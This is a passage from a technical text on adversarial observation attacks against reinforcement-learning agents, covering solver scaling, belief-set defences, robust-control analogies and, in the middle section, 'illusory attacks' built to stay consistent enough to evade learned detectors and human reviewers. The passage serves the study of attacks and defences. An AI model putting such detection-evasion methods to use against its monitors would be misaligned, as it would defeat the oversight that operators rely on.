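On the four-state game, the solver's value differed from 0 by about 10⁻⁸. For a larger test, Kaplowitz and colleagues used Freeway, the Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The agent made 12 decisions, one every 30 frames, over about six seconds of play.

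A fixed sequence of moves was optimal from the standard starting position, so false screens couldn't hurt the agent. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore used two starting positions at random points in the traffic, each equally likely. The adversary's budget was just large enough to make either starting screen look like the other, which takes a change of about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly.

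| Players | Value |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Agent and adversary both remember | 0.817 |
| Neither remembers | 0.759 |

In this game, giving both players memory helped the agent and removed about 60 per cent of the loss. The solver placed the middle figure between 0.8166 and 0.8169. The figure for memoryless players is only approximate, and the four-state game shows that the result of a memoryless game can depend on which player commits first. The test also covers only one game, with two starting positions that the researchers picked because the adversary could make them hard to tell apart.

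On random games with four actions per step, the computation required rose steeply with the number of steps. The figures for up to eight steps are averages over five games.

| Steps | States | Time in seconds | Rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52.5 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

Every two extra steps multiplied the number of states by about 16 and the solving time by 18 to 42. If the time kept growing by a factor of 40, a 12-step game would take about a day and a 14-step game more than a month. The 10-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Freeway took only 2.07 seconds despite its 12 steps, because many of its histories lead to equivalent situations that the solver could merge. But the simulated robots in the earlier sections act for up to 1,000 steps, which is far too many for an exact solution.

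Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Finding the worst attack on a given agent is still comparatively easy if the agent's memory can take finitely many values. The adversary's MDP then only has to include that memory in its state, and linear programming solves it in time polynomial in its size. Finding the best agent is harder. If every set B(s) contains a single state, the adversary has no choice to make, and the agent faces a POMDP whose observations are a fixed function of the state. Planning for such POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, so planning for SA-MDPs, which include them as special cases, is too. A polynomial-time method for all of these problems therefore almost certainly doesn't exist. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies both the attack and the defense in a wider setting, where the adversary may also manipulate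 states, actions and rewards.

### Attacks that look normal

The agents in these games know that an adversary is always present. In practice, an operator may only want to know whether there is one, and could switch to an emergency procedure if the history of observations looks wrong. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, measure how much harm an adversary can do without being detected. They consider detection necessary because the defences they tested were weak against large perturbations. At their larger perturbation budget, randomised smoothing improved results by 15 per cent on average and ATLA by 8 per cent.

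Franzmeyer and colleagues study an adversary that minimises the agent's reward subject to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the agent's records without an adversary and their distribution under attack. The divergence limits how reliably any statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, no test on the record does better than guessing, and they call the attack a perfect illusory attack.

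Their one-step example shows how this limit weakens the adversary. The environment starts in a rare state with probability ⅓ or a common state with probability ⅔. The right action earns 2 in the rare state and ½ in the common one, and a wrong action earns 0, so an agent that sees the true state earns 1 on average. An unrestricted adversary always shows the wrong state and reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees the rare state two thirds of the time, which repeated play would reveal. To preserve the original frequencies, the adversary always lies when the state is rare and lies half the time when it is common. The agent still sees the rare state a third of the time, but now earns ⅙ on average.

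When the system moves, the adversary's false observations must stay consistent over time. In the perfect attack, the adversary first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally likely if the starting distribution is symmetric. It then simulates the system from that false state, using the agent's real actions, and shows the results. Suppose the yacht starts 50 metres right of its track and the display shows it 50 metres left. The crew steers 50 metres to the right. The displayed yacht responds as a real one would and reaches the track, while the real yacht ends up 100 metres to the right of it. The record of readings and rudder orders contains no sign of the attack.

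Franzmeyer and colleagues tested four simulated tasks with a detector that had learned what normal episodes look like. They set it to raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of normal episodes. The table gives the agent's reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned adversary | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
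| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Attacks that stayed undetected did less damage, but only slightly less on CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole. The perfect attack had five times the budget of the two learned attacks and was still the weakest on Hopper, perhaps because mirroring the starting position matters little for a robot that starts almost upright.

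No test based only on observations and actions can detect the perfect illusory attack. The learned attack evaded this detector, but a better one might catch it. Training penalized its adversary whenever an observation departed from what the previous observation and action predicted, which only approximates the limit on the divergence.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and asked whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. The students marked 34 per cent of the normal videos as different, 32 per cent of those with an illusory attack and 81 per cent of those with an ordinary learned adversary. Because there were only ten students and they wrongly rejected a third of the normal videos, the study could have detected only a large difference.

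Detection still has some value as a defence because it forces the adversary to keep its false observations consistent. This can restrict the adversary severely if its budget ε is also small. The simulated pole and the real one start close together but soon fall in different directions, and the adversary must then either exceed its budget or show an inconsistent observation. A second source of information that the adversary doesn't control is an even better defence. On the yacht in 2013, for example, a glance at the wake would have contradicted the chart.

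### Defences that keep a set of possible states

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, build a defence on the reasoning of the first yacht example in this section. Their agent keeps a set M of every true state that could have produced its record. At the start, M contains all states within ε of the first observation. After each action, the agent replaces M with every state it could have reached from there, and then removes those that are more than ε from the new observation. It takes the action

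argmax over a of min over m in M of Q(m, a),

the one with the best worst case over the states in M. CARRL applies the same rule to the whole ball of radius ε around the latest observation, but Sun and Zheng also train Q with the rule and a simulated attacker in place.

If M becomes empty, either the adversary has exceeded its assumed budget or the model of the system is wrong, so the same calculation can detect a failed assumption.

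Intersecting sets exactly is infeasible in a large continuous state space, so Sun and Zheng approximate M. For states described by a few numbers, a recurrent network samples likely true states from the record. It is trained on episodes in which both the agent and the attacker act at random. For Atari screens, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, turns the observed screen into several clean ones. This version doesn't use the history. It relies on the fact that an attack that changes pixels slightly almost always produces a screen that the real game could never show.

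In a small world where the agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb, the recurrent version averaged 177 against the director-and-actor attack at ε = 0.5. An ordinary DQN agent averaged −36, an agent trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues −68, and one trained with WocaR −63. Under a gradient attack at the same budget, the agent averaged −71 with the max-min rule but not the learned belief, 46 with the belief but not the rule, and 176 with both. Each average covers only ten episodes, and the standard deviations were often around 100, but the gaps between the complete method and the others are large.

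On Pong with a budget of 15 grey levels, the diffusion version scored 19.3 against the director and actor, although it was trained with a budget of only one. The agents trained with the penalty or WocaR lost almost every point. At one grey level, those agents scored a perfect 21, while the diffusion agent scored 19.9. Most of this robustness comes from cleaning the screen, since an ordinary DQN agent behind the same diffusion model scored 18.8. The diffusion model also makes the agent slower to act.

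The attackers in these tests didn't try to manipulate the agent's belief, and Sun and Zheng leave the design of such an attacker as an open problem. A perfect illusory attack would be a natural candidate, because each of its observations follows from the one before. If it also stayed within ε, the phantom state and the true state would both always remain in M, so the max-min rule would still allow for the true state. The learned approximations don't guarantee this, because a recurrent network trained only on random attacks may well put all its samples near the phantom state.

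### Belief and cost-to-come

Both the belief in Kaplowitz and colleagues' game and the cost-to-come function W in output-feedback control summarise the whole history by assigning a number to each possible state. The controller needs different information to update each one.

Let b be the agent's belief, and let ν(o | s) be the probability that the adversary, given everything that has happened so far, shows o in state s. After observing o and taking action a, the new belief is proportional to

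Σₛ b(s) ν(o | s) p(s′ | s, a).

An agent that doesn't know ν can't calculate this. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that if the adversary has memory, even an agent that knows ν faces a POMDP whose states include the entire past. Updating W doesn't require knowing ν.

The two summaries also differ in whether they include past cost. Suppose a yacht is equally likely to be left or right of its track, and the voyage has already cost 5 if it is on the left and nothing if it is on the right. One rudder order will cost a further 1 on the left and 4 on the right. Another will cost 3 on the left and 0 on the right. The second order has the lower average cost, 1.5 against 2.5, and the past cost doesn't change this ranking because it adds the same average amount to both. But the first order has the lower worst-case total, 6 against 8. W therefore has to include the past cost of each state, which a belief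 leaves out.

The likeness is exact for the set of possible states. In an SA-MDP, define W at each state as the worst past cost over all histories that end there and fit the record, and treat every transition with positive probability as possible. The states where W is above −∞ are then the states in Sun and Zheng's set M, because both updates keep the same states at every step. Kaplowitz and colleagues also use this set in their proofs. Its update doesn't depend on the adversary's strategy, and every belief that could be correct gives probability zero to all states outside it.

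A second link is a limit theorem from control theory. James and Baras describe how they first obtained W from a risk-sensitive stochastic problem of the kind that Whittle studied. In that problem, the controller needs a summary that resembles a probability density over states, weighted by the exponential of past cost. As the noise shrinks and the aversion to risk grows in proportion, the logarithm of this summary, suitably scaled, tends to W, because the scaled logarithm of a sum of exponentials comes to depend only on the largest term. For costs of 3 and 2, (1/k) log(e³ᵏ + e²ᵏ) is 3.31 at k = 1 and 3.000005 at k = 10. The noise in that problem has a fixed distribution, so the theorem connects W to the belief of a controller facing random noise and doesn't cover a belief that depends on an adversary's strategy.

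Each summary is also sufficient in its own game. James and Baras prove this for W as their main result. In the one-sided game, the optimal value depends on the record only through the belief and the set of possible states. The parallel is loose, because the agent doesn't use the belief to play. The adversary does, since it knows its own strategy and can compute what the agent ought to believe.

When following the solver's strategy, the agent keeps a different list of numbers, a guaranteed minimum expected future reward for each possible state. After each action and observation, it replaces the list with another that the solver has prepared. It can do this without knowing the adversary's strategy, and the guarantee holds whatever the adversary does.

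This list is a closer counterpart to W than the belief is. A controller that has promised a total cost of at most G must keep the future cost to at most G − W(x) if the present state is x, so W also amounts to a guarantee for each possible state. The comparison is only an analogy, because W follows from the record by a fixed formula, whereas the solver has to choose how the agent's guarantees change after each observation, since they are averages over chance and over the agent's own random choices. The analogy also doesn't extend Bernhard's principle to the SA-MDP. In the four-state game, if the agent opens with A and the adversary then shows blue, the true state could be green or blue. The agent's best reply depends on how often the adversary shows blue in each of those states, which planning for a single worst state would ignore.
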